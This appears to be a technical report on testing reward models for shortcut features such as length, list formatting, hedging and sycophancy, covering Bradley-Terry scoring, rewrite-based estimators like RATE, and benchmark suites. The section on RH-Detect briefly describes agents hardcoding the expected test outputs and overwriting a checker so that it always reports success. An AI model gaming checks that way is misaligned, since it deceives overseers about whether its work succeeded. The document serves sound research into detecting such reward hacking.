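# Reward Hacking Probes for Reward Models

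## What is a reward model, and when is a feature it rewards a shortcut?

A reward model is a model trained to take a prompt and a response and return one number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use that number in place of a human judge because training can require scores for far more answers than people could read. But if a reward model gives higher scores for something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone, a language model trained to score well can learn to produce that instead of better answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores rise this way while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls. Reward hacking probes are controlled tests that check whether the reward model itself rewards such features, ideally before anyone uses it to train a language model.

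*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple case using questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each question was paired with a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. A language model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words while keeping it correct. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at scoring the original correct answer above the wrong one, but it scored the padded version above the same wrong answer at a high rate. So on many of these questions, it must have scored the padded solution higher than the shorter original, although both were correct.

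### How pairwise choices become a score

The usual training data for a reward model consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one that a person (or sometimes another model) chose. To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give it in this form, for two responses A and B to one prompt:

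P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. When A scores higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to the probability the model gives to people preferring the rejected response. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 has a weight of 0.27, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a weight of 0.73.

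The formula depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

The bigger difficulty is that the data record which response annotators chose, but not why. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, a public collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether a response was a list would fit those choices best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. The bonus would be the same whether the lists made the answers clearer or the more careful answers happened to come as lists. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem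 of identifiability: many reward functions explain the same choices equally well, and a larger sample of such choices does not remove the ambiguity.

### Two uses that put pressure on the score

A 0.64 bonus matters because developers use the scores for selection and training. The policy is the language model whose responses are scored.

The simpler use is best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, drew 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama model and used each of five reward models to select one. Because only responses to the same prompt are compared, a reward model's bias toward length affects the selection only as far as those 64 responses differ in length.

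Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy towards text that the reward model never met in training. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before optimisation:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

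The average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy under this objective takes the reference policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is a list and gets the 0.64 bonus, and the reference policy writes the list 10% of the time and the prose version 90% of the time. The list's share rises to 17% with β at 1 and to over 98% with β at 0.1. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they shift the policy in the same direction.

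Multiplying every score by ten also has the same effect in the formula as dividing β by ten. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce quite different policies. A test that records only which response scored higher cannot detect that difference.

Both uses also change which responses the reward model scores. A tester works on an audit distribution, meaning a fixed set of prompts and responses. An optimised policy writes its own responses, which together with their prompts form the policy-induced distribution. The two distributions can differ greatly because optimisation favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. If optimisation goes on long enough, the score (the proxy reward) may keep rising while the true reward, the quality people want, falls. This is called over-optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a reward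 model's reliance on a feature depends on both the model and the set of responses used to measure it. The same reward model can show almost no reliance on length in the audit and a marked reliance on it in the optimised policy's output.

### An exact definition, and some hard cases

In this literature, a feature is any function that assigns a number to a prompt and response. Some features are easy to compute. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type. Others, such as flattery or vagueness, need a human or a language model to rate them.

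Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features, the expected true reward does not depend on it. Writing R for the true reward and φ for the feature:

E[R | x, other features, φ] = E[R | x, other features]

A feature φ is a shortcut if the reward model's score rises with it even though φ adds no information about the response's expected quality once the prompt and the other features are known. The padded GSM8K solutions are an example if the true reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The extra 300 words don't change whether it is correct, but the DeBERTa-based model still raises its score.

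The definition is relative to an audit distribution and a list of features. It also requires responses that differ in φ but match on everything else. Such responses can be hard to find. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks, which can't be numerous in a very short response. If a feature couldn't vary by itself at all, it would count as spurious only because there were no responses to compare.

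Length is harder to classify outside arithmetic. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length bias with a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short answer names a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one makes the same points in more elaborate wording, but it also mentions half an hour of daily aerobic activity and connects stress with cortisol, so the extra length is part padding and part information. Whether length counts as spurious here depends on which other features the tester measures. If they include the amount of relevant information, length may well come out as spurious, because any advantage of the longer answer comes from that information. If they don't, length becomes a clue to how much information an answer contains, so the expected true reward does depend on length.

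Whether a list improves a response depends on the prompt. A numbered list is better than a paragraph for someone who wants installation steps, but someone who asks for condolences probably wants no list at all. A feature is spurious only if it makes no difference across essentially the whole audit distribution, so a modest share of prompts like the installation request is enough to make list formatting "structurally relevant", the opposite class. A reward model that gives lists the same bonus on every prompt is still wrong on the prompts where a list doesn't help.

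When a user states something true and asks for confirmation, an accurate response has to agree, so a tester cannot remove the agreement while keeping the accuracy. The tester can still vary how the response agrees, for example by adding praise for the question or repeating the user's phrases. A tester can also compare prompts where the user is right with prompts where the user is wrong, to see whether the score depends on accuracy or on agreement with the user.

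Most features that reward models pick up carry some real signal about quality along with something else. Lamparth and colleagues' main example is length, which contributes to completeness but also reflects hedging, flattery and verbosity. Their definition classes such features as relevant, and they accept that it will therefore miss some shortcuts. For practical testing, a looser definition is more useful, in which a shortcut feature is one that raises the score more than it improves the response. The strict definition covers the extreme case where the response doesn't improve at all.

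### Why zero sensitivity is often the wrong target

A reward model that entirely ignores a partly informative feature loses useful information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues on two methods for removing the effect of length from a reward model's scores. Both methods weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered the model's overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

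A reward model can also reasonably prefer shorter answers. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model built on Qwen3-32B scores several answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone gets the highest score, and adding the city's correct nickname lowers it. This would count as a fault in a test that required scores not to depend on length, even though the question asked only for a name.

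A tester therefore needs another reference point, and human preference is one candidate. Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs (two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature under test) and compared four reward models with human judges. They report a skew rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the response with more of the feature. The skew rate for length was 60.1%, whereas people chose the longer response only 33.7% of the time. The skew rate for list-like structure was 89.5%, but people preferred the structured responses about as often as the reward models did. Comparing the skew rates with an even 50% instead of with human preferences would make structure look like by far the worse problem, even though the reward models and people disagreed more about length.

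Ignoring the baseline can also misdirect repairs. When the same researchers fine-tuned the reward models against each feature, disagreement with people over structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs. For sycophancy, where the reward models had initially favored the flattering version less than people did, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. With 100 pairs per feature, neither rise is statistically distinguishable from no change, so this is weak evidence of harm. The results also provide no evidence that lowering these skew rates brought the models closer to human judgement.

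Human preference itself only approximates the true reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each pair, and on length the agreement rate was 71.9% even with ties and fully split votes removed. People also share some of the biases under test. Lamparth and colleagues collect studies in which annotators favour responses that match a user's beliefs and are less likely to catch factual errors in assertive text. A reward model could therefore match its human baseline on flattery and still reward flattery too much.

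When questions have known correct answers, a correctness condition avoids this problem. On GSM8K, Fein and colleagues require a reward model to pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. This doesn't require neutrality towards length. By that standard, several newer reward models fail in the opposite direction from the DeBERTa-based one. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, but the resulting models penalise verbosity so much that they score some concise wrong answers above longer correct ones.

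For expressions of doubt, Fein and colleagues require a reward model to rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last, so a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A model can't do both if it ignores hedging or responds to it the same way whether or not the answer is right. The condition is harder to apply to a letter of advice or a poem, which has no answer key, so a tester has to rely on noisy human judgement.

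### Two meanings of "probe", and a neighbouring problem

The probes described so far are behavioural. They change one feature of a response and record how the score changes, which requires only the ability to submit text and read the score. Interpretability researchers also use "probe" to mean a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks a feature. Fein and colleagues build one for length by recording the reward model's final-layer activations on verbose correct answers and on concise ones, averaging each group and subtracting one average from the other. This requires access to the model's internals and provides different evidence, since a reward model might represent length internally without length affecting the score much. In this report, "probe" alone means the behavioural test, and "activation probe" means the internal direction.

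"Reward hacking" has even more meanings. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) sorts examples from eleven public datasets into six categories. Two of these, output style gaming and sycophancy, are the kind of behaviour that shortcuts in a learned reward model encourage. The other four are evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. The examples include a program that hardcodes the expected outputs of a known test instead of solving the task, and an agent that overwrites a checking function so that it always reports success.

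These cases differ in where the fault lies. When a policy pads its answers to raise its score from a reward model, the scoring function is intact and gives the scores its training produced. An agent that rewrites the checker has changed the scoring function. A hardcoded solution leaves the checker alone and exploits how little it checks, but the checker is typically code with a pass condition and has no learned preference for one style over another. Behavioural probes can find a preference for padding before any policy exists, because the preference belongs to the reward model. Whether an agent with file system access will edit a test depends on the agent and its environment, so it can't be determined by having a reward model score padded prose.

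## How is one feature isolated from the rest of a response?

Making a response longer also changes its content, since the added words may be informative, repetitive or misleading. To test whether a reward model rewards length itself, researchers need responses that differ in length but not in anything else that could affect the score. They have looked for such responses in existing data, written them from templates, had language models rewrite one version into another, and built them around answers that they can check.

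### Correlations in existing responses

The cheapest method is to score a set of responses that already exists and compare the average for those that have the feature with the average for those that don't:

naive effect = mean r(x, y) with the feature − mean r(x, y) without it

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive estimator and use sentiment to show what is wrong with it. If the most negative responses in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference in average scores includes the effect of those flaws. A tester may then report a large effect of sentiment for a reward model that ignores sentiment. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

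Quality is the main confounder for length. People who take more trouble over an answer often write more, so a reward model that tracked quality perfectly could still give longer responses higher scores on average. A positive correlation between length and score can't distinguish that reward model from one that rewards extra words. Regression can adjust only for features the tester has measured.

Pooling responses to different prompts adds another error, because scores are only comparable within a prompt. If history questions draw long answers and also happen to get high scores, length will correlate with score across all prompts even if it has no effect within any of them. Correlating length and score separately for each prompt avoids this. Fein and colleagues do this in one test, with 64 candidate responses to each of 512 prompts. The longer responses to a prompt may still be the better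 ones, though, so the correlation could partly reflect quality.

How much people seem to like a feature can depend on whether it is isolated. Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated five features with human preferences, first in a sample of reward model training data and then in pairs built to isolate each feature. The correlation was substantially higher in the isolated pairs for list-like structure, lower for jargon and about the same for the other three. They suggest that a feature is more noticeable in isolation, whereas in the training data it often occurs alongside other differences.

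The within-prompt correlation between length and score can help predict which responses best-of-N selects, because best-of-N chooses among responses as the policy wrote them, without isolating any one feature. If the longer candidates for a prompt tend to score higher, best-of-N will tend to pick longer ones, whatever the reason. But the correlation can't establish that the reward model responds to length itself.

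### Fixed templates

A template gives the tester complete control over the wording. To test hedging, Fein and colleagues write each answer in two forms, one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other beginning "The answer is". The question and the answer are the same in both, so any difference in score must come from the opening words.

The hedge expresses doubt, but it also adds seven words and introduces a first-person speaker, so a reward model that penalised length or the first person would appear to penalise doubt. Replacing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here is my reply to your question:", would show how much of the effect remains when the response expresses no doubt.

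Another of their templates adds a confidence rating of low, medium or high to the end of an answer. Earlier work had used ratings from 0 to 10, but Fein and colleagues found that some models favoured particular numbers on such scales, which could easily look like a preference for confidence.

Some tests don't need to change the response. To study the order of answer options, the same researchers list the options in the prompt and move the correct one from first to last place. The response is the same text both times, so differences in writing style can't explain the result. Because the prompt changes, they compare not raw scores but how often the correct answer outscores the other options under each ordering.

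A template test only shows how a reward model scores that particular wording. The model might penalise "I'm not entirely sure" but not "probably" or a stated margin of error. Testing several wordings of the same hedge would show whether the result generalises. Templates also work only for features that a tester can add by formula, such as a hedge, a compliment or a row of bold headings. A tester can't make a detailed paragraph vague by adding a fixed phrase.

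### Rewriting with a language model

To vary vagueness, sentiment or complexity, researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite an existing response. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o and told it, for example, to make a response longer "but change *nothing* else". The method is cheap enough to use at scale. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews and then rewriting the results cost them about $60.

The rewrite instruction effectively defines the feature. Asking for a more helpful response produces different rewrites than asking for a more helpful response with additional relevant information. Reber and colleagues therefore recommend generating some rewrites, reading them and revising the instruction until the intended feature changes. For instance, they found that when a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to answer.

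Some responses don't have the feature in any meaningful sense. One response in Reber and colleagues' data is a question to a user about whether folded clothes should all be the same size or perfectly square. GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, which produced the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A neutral question has no sentiment to reverse, so the score of the new version mostly reflects the odd wording. Reber and colleagues therefore used only datasets in which the feature applied throughout.

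Even when a rewrite changes the target feature as intended, it changes other things too. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when not asked to. If a tester compares an original containing typos with a longer, corrected rewrite, the difference in score reflects both the added length and the corrections.

### How rewriting twice removes the rewriter's side effects

Ideally, each response would come as an exact counterfactual pair, y(1) with the feature and y(0) without it. Statisticians call the average difference in score the average treatment effect:

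ATE = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

A dataset contains only one of the two versions of a response, so a rewriter produces the other, imperfectly. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) accounts for this by rewriting that new version to restore the feature's original value. It then compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original response.

Suppose a short response scores 5.0. A language model lengthens it, and the longer version scores 5.9. The model then shortens the longer version, and the result scores 5.4. Comparing the longer version with the original gives an effect of 0.9 for length. But the shortened version still scores 0.4 more than the original. If these two are about the same length, the 0.4 comes from something else the model did, such as correcting the grammar. Both rewrites include those changes, so the difference between them, 5.9 − 5.4 = 0.5, is a better estimate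 of the effect of length.

Written generally, with Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it, the estimate for a single response is:

- if y starts without the feature: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
- if y starts with the feature: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

The average effect over responses that started without the feature is the effect on the untreated (ATU), and the average over those that started with it is the effect on the treated (ATT). The overall estimate weights each by its share of the data, so if 300 of 1,000 responses started long, the ATT counts for 30%. The ATU and ATT can differ because padding a short answer can change the score by a different amount than trimming a long one. The ATU is probably the better estimate to check first for a tester who worries that a policy will learn to pad short answers.

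The table shows the invented example alongside three responses that Reber and colleagues published with their scores. Each estimate is the score with the feature minus the score without it. The original film review had the feature (its first letter was a vowel), so its single-rewrite estimate is the original's score minus the rewrite's.

| Response and feature | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
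|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, length | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Answer about shooter games, length | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Answer about stretching, length | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Film review full of typos, opening vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The original answer about shooter games was an informal post without capital letters. It kept most of the score it had gained from lengthening when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain probably came from tidier prose. The eight randomly chosen length examples in the appendix of *RATE*, which include this one, show the same pattern. Their single-rewrite estimates average 0.019, and their RATE estimates average 0.002. These examples show how large the rewriter's side effects can be compared with the effect under test, though eight responses are far too few to establish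 how much that reward model values length.

The stretching answer is a more awkward case because the correction reverses the sign. The original has about 70 words, the long version nearly 120 and the final version under 60. The second rewrite therefore shortened the answer too much, and it also dropped a link that the first had kept. RATE's estimate for any single response can be wrong, and the method relies on such errors averaging out over many responses.

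### The assumptions behind the correction

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are right on average and that their typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. The proof requires bounded scores, independently sampled responses, and two assumptions about the rewriter and the reward model. To state these two assumptions, they divide a response's features into the target feature w, the features z that the rewriter never alters (such as topic or language), and the features e that it might alter (such as grammar).

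One assumption is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it lengthens or shortens a response, the features e in its output come from the same distribution. This holds if it always fixes typos, and could also hold if it fixes them only sometimes but equally often in both directions.

The other assumption is that the reward model's score is a sum of two parts, with no interaction between the features e and the rest:

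r = f(x, w, z) + g(x, e)

Under this assumption, fixing a typo adds the same amount to the score of a long response as to that of a short one.

For a response that started long, the twice-rewritten version has an expected score of f(x, 1, z) + E[g(x, e)], and the once-rewritten version has f(x, 0, z) + E[g(x, e)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the g terms and leaves f(x, 1, z) − f(x, 0, z), the effect of length. The original can't be used in the comparison because its grammar came from a different writer.

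Real rewriters may break the first assumption by polishing a little more on each pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true effect of length is 0.5 and each pass adds 0.4 for polish. A short response that scores 5.0 rises to 5.9 when lengthened and then falls to 5.8 when shortened again, so RATE's estimate is 0.1. A long response that scores 5.5 falls to 5.4 when shortened and then rises to 6.3 when lengthened again, so RATE's estimate is 0.9. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the average is 0.5. A wide gap between the ATU and the ATT is therefore worth investigating, although the two can differ for legitimate reasons.

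Bharadwaj and colleagues use RATE to make their pairs and always amplify the feature before reducing it, so polish that accumulates across rewrites would not average out in their data. This may not matter much, because GPT-4o wrote the original responses as well as the rewrites, so rewriting probably added less polish.

Violating the second assumption is less serious. If side effects interact with length but don't depend on direction, RATE's estimate is still meaningful. It measures the effect of length in text that the rewriter has tidied, which may differ from the effect in a policy's own text.

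Reber and colleagues describe the theorem's assumptions as sufficient conditions and claim only that it shows imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in some situations. Experiments are needed to test whether the rewrites do so in practice.

### What RATE's own validation found

Testing an estimator requires a case where the true effect is known. For one test, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect a reward model's score: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They inserted typos only into reviews that began with one. As they corrupted a larger share of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, as though an opening vowel lowered the score, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

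They also replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which likewise takes text and returns one number, but whose output should not depend on length. From about 9,000 film reviews, they built a series of datasets in which the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed greatly across the series. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

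An estimator that always returned zero would pass both of these tests. A third experiment partly addresses this by estimating the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, an open reward model, which should be positive. As the researchers strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity in the data, the naive estimate rose while both rewrite-based estimates stayed fairly constant, with RATE's changing less. The true size of that effect is unknown, so the experiments are good evidence that RATE resists confounding in the data but weaker evidence that it measures the size of a real effect correctly.

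The correction also matters outside constructed cases. On several leading reward models, the naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment.

### Holding correctness fixed

RATE measures how much a feature changes the score, but whether that change is a mistake depends on whether the response got better. The GSM8K test of length partly settles this by using questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, attempt each problem 100 times. They checked the final answers and sampled one correct attempt and one wrong one. The same model then wrote the padded version when told to explain every step, add context and keep the answer. Using one model for all three texts limits the differences in style between them.

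Counting how often a reward model scores each correct solution above the wrong one lets a tester measure errors instead of relying on taste. The result can also contradict a correlation between a feature and the score. On RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B tends to give longer responses higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.27). On GSM8K, however, lengthening the correct solutions made the model less likely to score them above the wrong ones. The two sets cover different subjects, which may explain some of the contrast, but a tester who saw only the correlation would have expected the opposite result.

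A reward model might score a padded correct solution lower because it penalises length, or because it detects correctness less reliably in a long text and so gives a middling score. A padded wrong solution would help distinguish these explanations, because padding should lower a wrong solution's score if the model penalises length but raise it if the model has more trouble detecting correctness. The GSM8K test has no padded wrong solution, whereas the hedging test has all four combinations of right or wrong and direct or hedged.

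Correctness control also relies on a single rewrite, so only the verbose solution has gone through an extra round of editing. Shortening it again, as RATE does, would show how much that editing contributed. A tester would also have to check the added steps, because they can contain errors even when the final answer matches.

Tests of sycophancy use a related control. Fein and colleagues add a suggested answer to the user's message and record whether the reward model still scores the correct answer highest. They keep only the questions that the model gets right without a suggestion. Otherwise, the model might favor a wrong suggestion because it could not identify the correct answer, in which case deferring to the user could be reasonable.

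None of this is possible without an answer key, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests use verifiable tasks.

### Matched pairs that differ by a flaw

The methods so far change a superficial feature and try to keep quality constant. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of responses, one sound and one flawed, and the flawed response is meant to match the sound one in length, structure and register. A reward model fails on a pair if it gives the flawed response an equal or higher score.

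Most of the pairs (784) concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and sound responses, starting from examples written by language models and samples from existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound response to introduce one specified flaw, for example by making up an authority, skipping a step in the reasoning, reversing the burden of proof or removing a necessary caveat. Three law students reviewed the results under the attorneys' supervision. The flawed responses averaged 1.01 times as many words as the sound ones. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark of general instructions, and include polished answers to a question slightly different from the one in the prompt.

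Because the versions have about the same length and layout, a general preference for long or well-formatted answers can't explain a failure. The method is therefore well suited to finding flaws that a reward model fails to penalize, but it is less informative about what the model rewards instead. Suppose a response with an invented court case scores higher than one without. The reward model may reward citations whether or not they are real, or it may be unable to tell a real case from an invented one and be responding to some other change in the wording. Adding a real citation to one copy of the sound response and an invented one to another would help separate these explanations.

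Individual pairs can also differ in length even when the average length ratio is 1.01, because the differences can cancel out. A tester can check the ratio for each pair. The responses in each legal pair also differ in authorship, since only the flawed one went through GPT-5-mini. Having the same model paraphrase the sound response without adding a flaw would remove most of this difference.

### What can still go wrong with a pair

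RATE removes side effects that occur in both directions of rewriting, but not changes that are added and removed along with the target feature. For example, lengthening a response often adds information and shortening it removes information, so the estimated effect of length still includes the effect of information. Researchers can address this by measuring other features in both final versions, including the number of distinct claims, paragraphs and formatting marks, and discarding or separately analysing pairs in which they differ. They also need to measure the target feature to confirm that it changed. In one example from Reber and colleagues, all three versions of a passage have exactly the same score, probably because the rewriter returned it unchanged. Such pairs pull the estimated effect towards zero.

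The instructions used to create a pair of responses can introduce a second difference between them. Bharadwaj and colleagues create vague responses by asking for an overview that touches on a wider range of points without detail, and reverse this by asking for more depth on the most relevant point. The pair therefore differs in breadth as well as precision. For structure, their appendix gives the instruction for removing agreement with the user as the reverse step. This may only be a copying error, but if they did use that instruction, the supposedly unstructured response could have kept its list. Anyone building pairs can catch such problems by checking that one instruction undoes the other.

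A rewriter's style can affect scores even when the content stays the same. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, relative to a panel of other models, and found mostly weak correlations with reward models' scores. RATE cancels the rewriter's style if it is equally strong in both final versions. Reber and colleagues check for such side effects by comparing the scores of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten versions, which would have the same distribution if only the target feature had changed. The distributions differed visibly in their sentiment data. A tester can also repeat the experiment with a rewriter from another model family, or plant an artificial correlation, as Reber and colleagues did with typos, and see whether the estimate changes.

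Rewriting a response can change its meaning in ways that are easy to miss in a large dataset. When asked to make a response less positive, GPT-4o changed a sentence that called potatoes, tomatoes and okra popular choices to say they were unpopular. The score fell, but the sentence had become false as well as negative. Rewriting it back made it both positive and true again, so the second rewrite couldn't reveal the problem. In another case, a statement about medication for anxiety became "There are pills and talking", and when GPT-4o tried to make it helpful again, it produced a request for more details.

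If there is an answer key, a tester can recheck the answer after each rewrite. Otherwise, someone has to read the pairs. Reber and colleagues concede that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective, though they found it fairly easy to do by looking at the output. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences on the same pairs, which offer a partial check. If people strongly favour the longer version, it may contain something useful that the shorter one lacks. But they may also just like longer answers, so it helps to read their written reasons as well as their votes.

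A pair can pass all these checks and still consist of text that no policy would write. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that their synthetic edits may not cover all the ways a feature appears in practice. This mismatch is one source of the gap that Lamparth and colleagues describe between the audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution. A tester can narrow the gap by starting from responses sampled from the policy and checking how probable the rewritten versions are under that policy. The tester can also compare the pairs' results with the within-prompt correlations in the policy's own samples. If pairs show a strong effect of length but longer samples from the policy score no higher than shorter ones, the pairs may contain a kind of padding that the policy doesn't yet produce, or something else in the policy's longer answers may be lowering their scores. Repeating the measurement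 on samples taken during training would show whether the policy has begun to produce that padding.

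## What should a test suite contain, and how should it be scored?

A reward model can ignore padding and still reward an invented court case, so testers need tests for many features and a common way to score them. Published suites differ in design. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines correct and wrong answers with three writing styles. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the response pairs in RewardBench, an earlier public benchmark, in ways that should not change which response is better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies formal hypothesis tests to similar alterations. RewardHackBench (Liu, Bo and colleagues) consists of the matched pairs described above, in which one response has a planted flaw. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying the internals of reward models that includes a small detector for five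 familiar biases.

| Suite | What changes | What stays fixed | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Correctness and style, in every combination | Prompt and, mostly, the model that wrote the responses | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Accuracy in easy, normal and hard comparisons |
| reWordBench | Wording, noise or layout, usually in both responses | Which response is better | 28 transformations of RewardBench items | Fall in accuracy |
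| Reward Auditor | Noise in the prompt, or the style, wording or language of the responses | Which response is better | Ten perturbations of RM-Bench items | Size and significance of the loss of confidence |
| RewardHackBench | One planted flaw | Approximate length, structure and register | 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories | Share of pairs in which the sound response scores higher |
| reward-lens detector | One of five features | The rest of the content, in principle | One to three pairs per feature | Cohen's d |

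### Altering one response or both

Many earlier benchmarks used a strong language model to write the better response and a weaker one to write the worse response. A reward model could then do well by recognising the stronger model's style. To prevent this, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses, except for harmful requests, where an uncensored version of Llama wrote the bad answer. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each question and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they got GPT-4o to add factual errors, which human annotators then confirmed.

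GPT-4o's answers were long and full of Markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had GPT-4o produce two more versions of each answer, one without the Markdown and one that briefly summarised the content. They compared each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones. A comparison is normal when the styles match, easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard when the wrong one does. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, among the best of nearly 40 reward models, averaged 70.1% accuracy but only 46.6% in the hard comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

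In one of their examples, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48 on another reward model, and the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement" scored 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version's score to 4.66.

An average over all subjects can hide most of the problem, because safety items can lift a model's score even if style misleads it nearly everywhere else. When Liu, Bo and colleagues ran the hard comparisons on an updated version of that Skywork model, its accuracy was 33% for chat, 33% for code and 37% for maths, but 98% for harmful requests that a model should refuse and 86% for harmless ones that sound alarming.

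Responses in the same style can still differ in length. In RM-Bench's chat items, the detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) when correct and 406 when wrong. A reward model that favours longer responses would lose some accuracy even in the normal comparisons. The maths responses are much closer in length, at 500 and 504 tokens.

In most of reWordBench's tests, by contrast, Wu and colleagues alter both responses or only the prompt. They add quotation marks, typing errors or spaces around punctuation, paraphrase the text, or translate it into Spanish and back five times. Ten quotation marks on either side of an answer arguably make it worse, so a lower score would be reasonable, but if both answers have them, the better one should still score higher. The accuracy of a reward model that the researchers trained in the usual way fell from 93.6%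 to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning, averaged over the applicable transformations.

Falls like these show that the model's ranking is unstable, but they don't show that it rewards a particular feature. Suppose quotation marks add a bonus b to any response. Then

[r(x, A) + b] − [r(x, B) + b] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the ranking never changes. A reward model with a large, uniform bonus for quotation marks would pass. To find the bonus, a tester has to add the quotation marks to only one response.

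One of reWordBench's maths tests does treat the correct and wrong responses differently. In RewardBench, every correct maths solution gives its final answer in a typeset box, and every wrong one gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Much of its apparent skill at maths had come from the layout, but not all, since 73% is still well above chance. Anyone building a suite should look for similar accidental differences between its good and bad responses.

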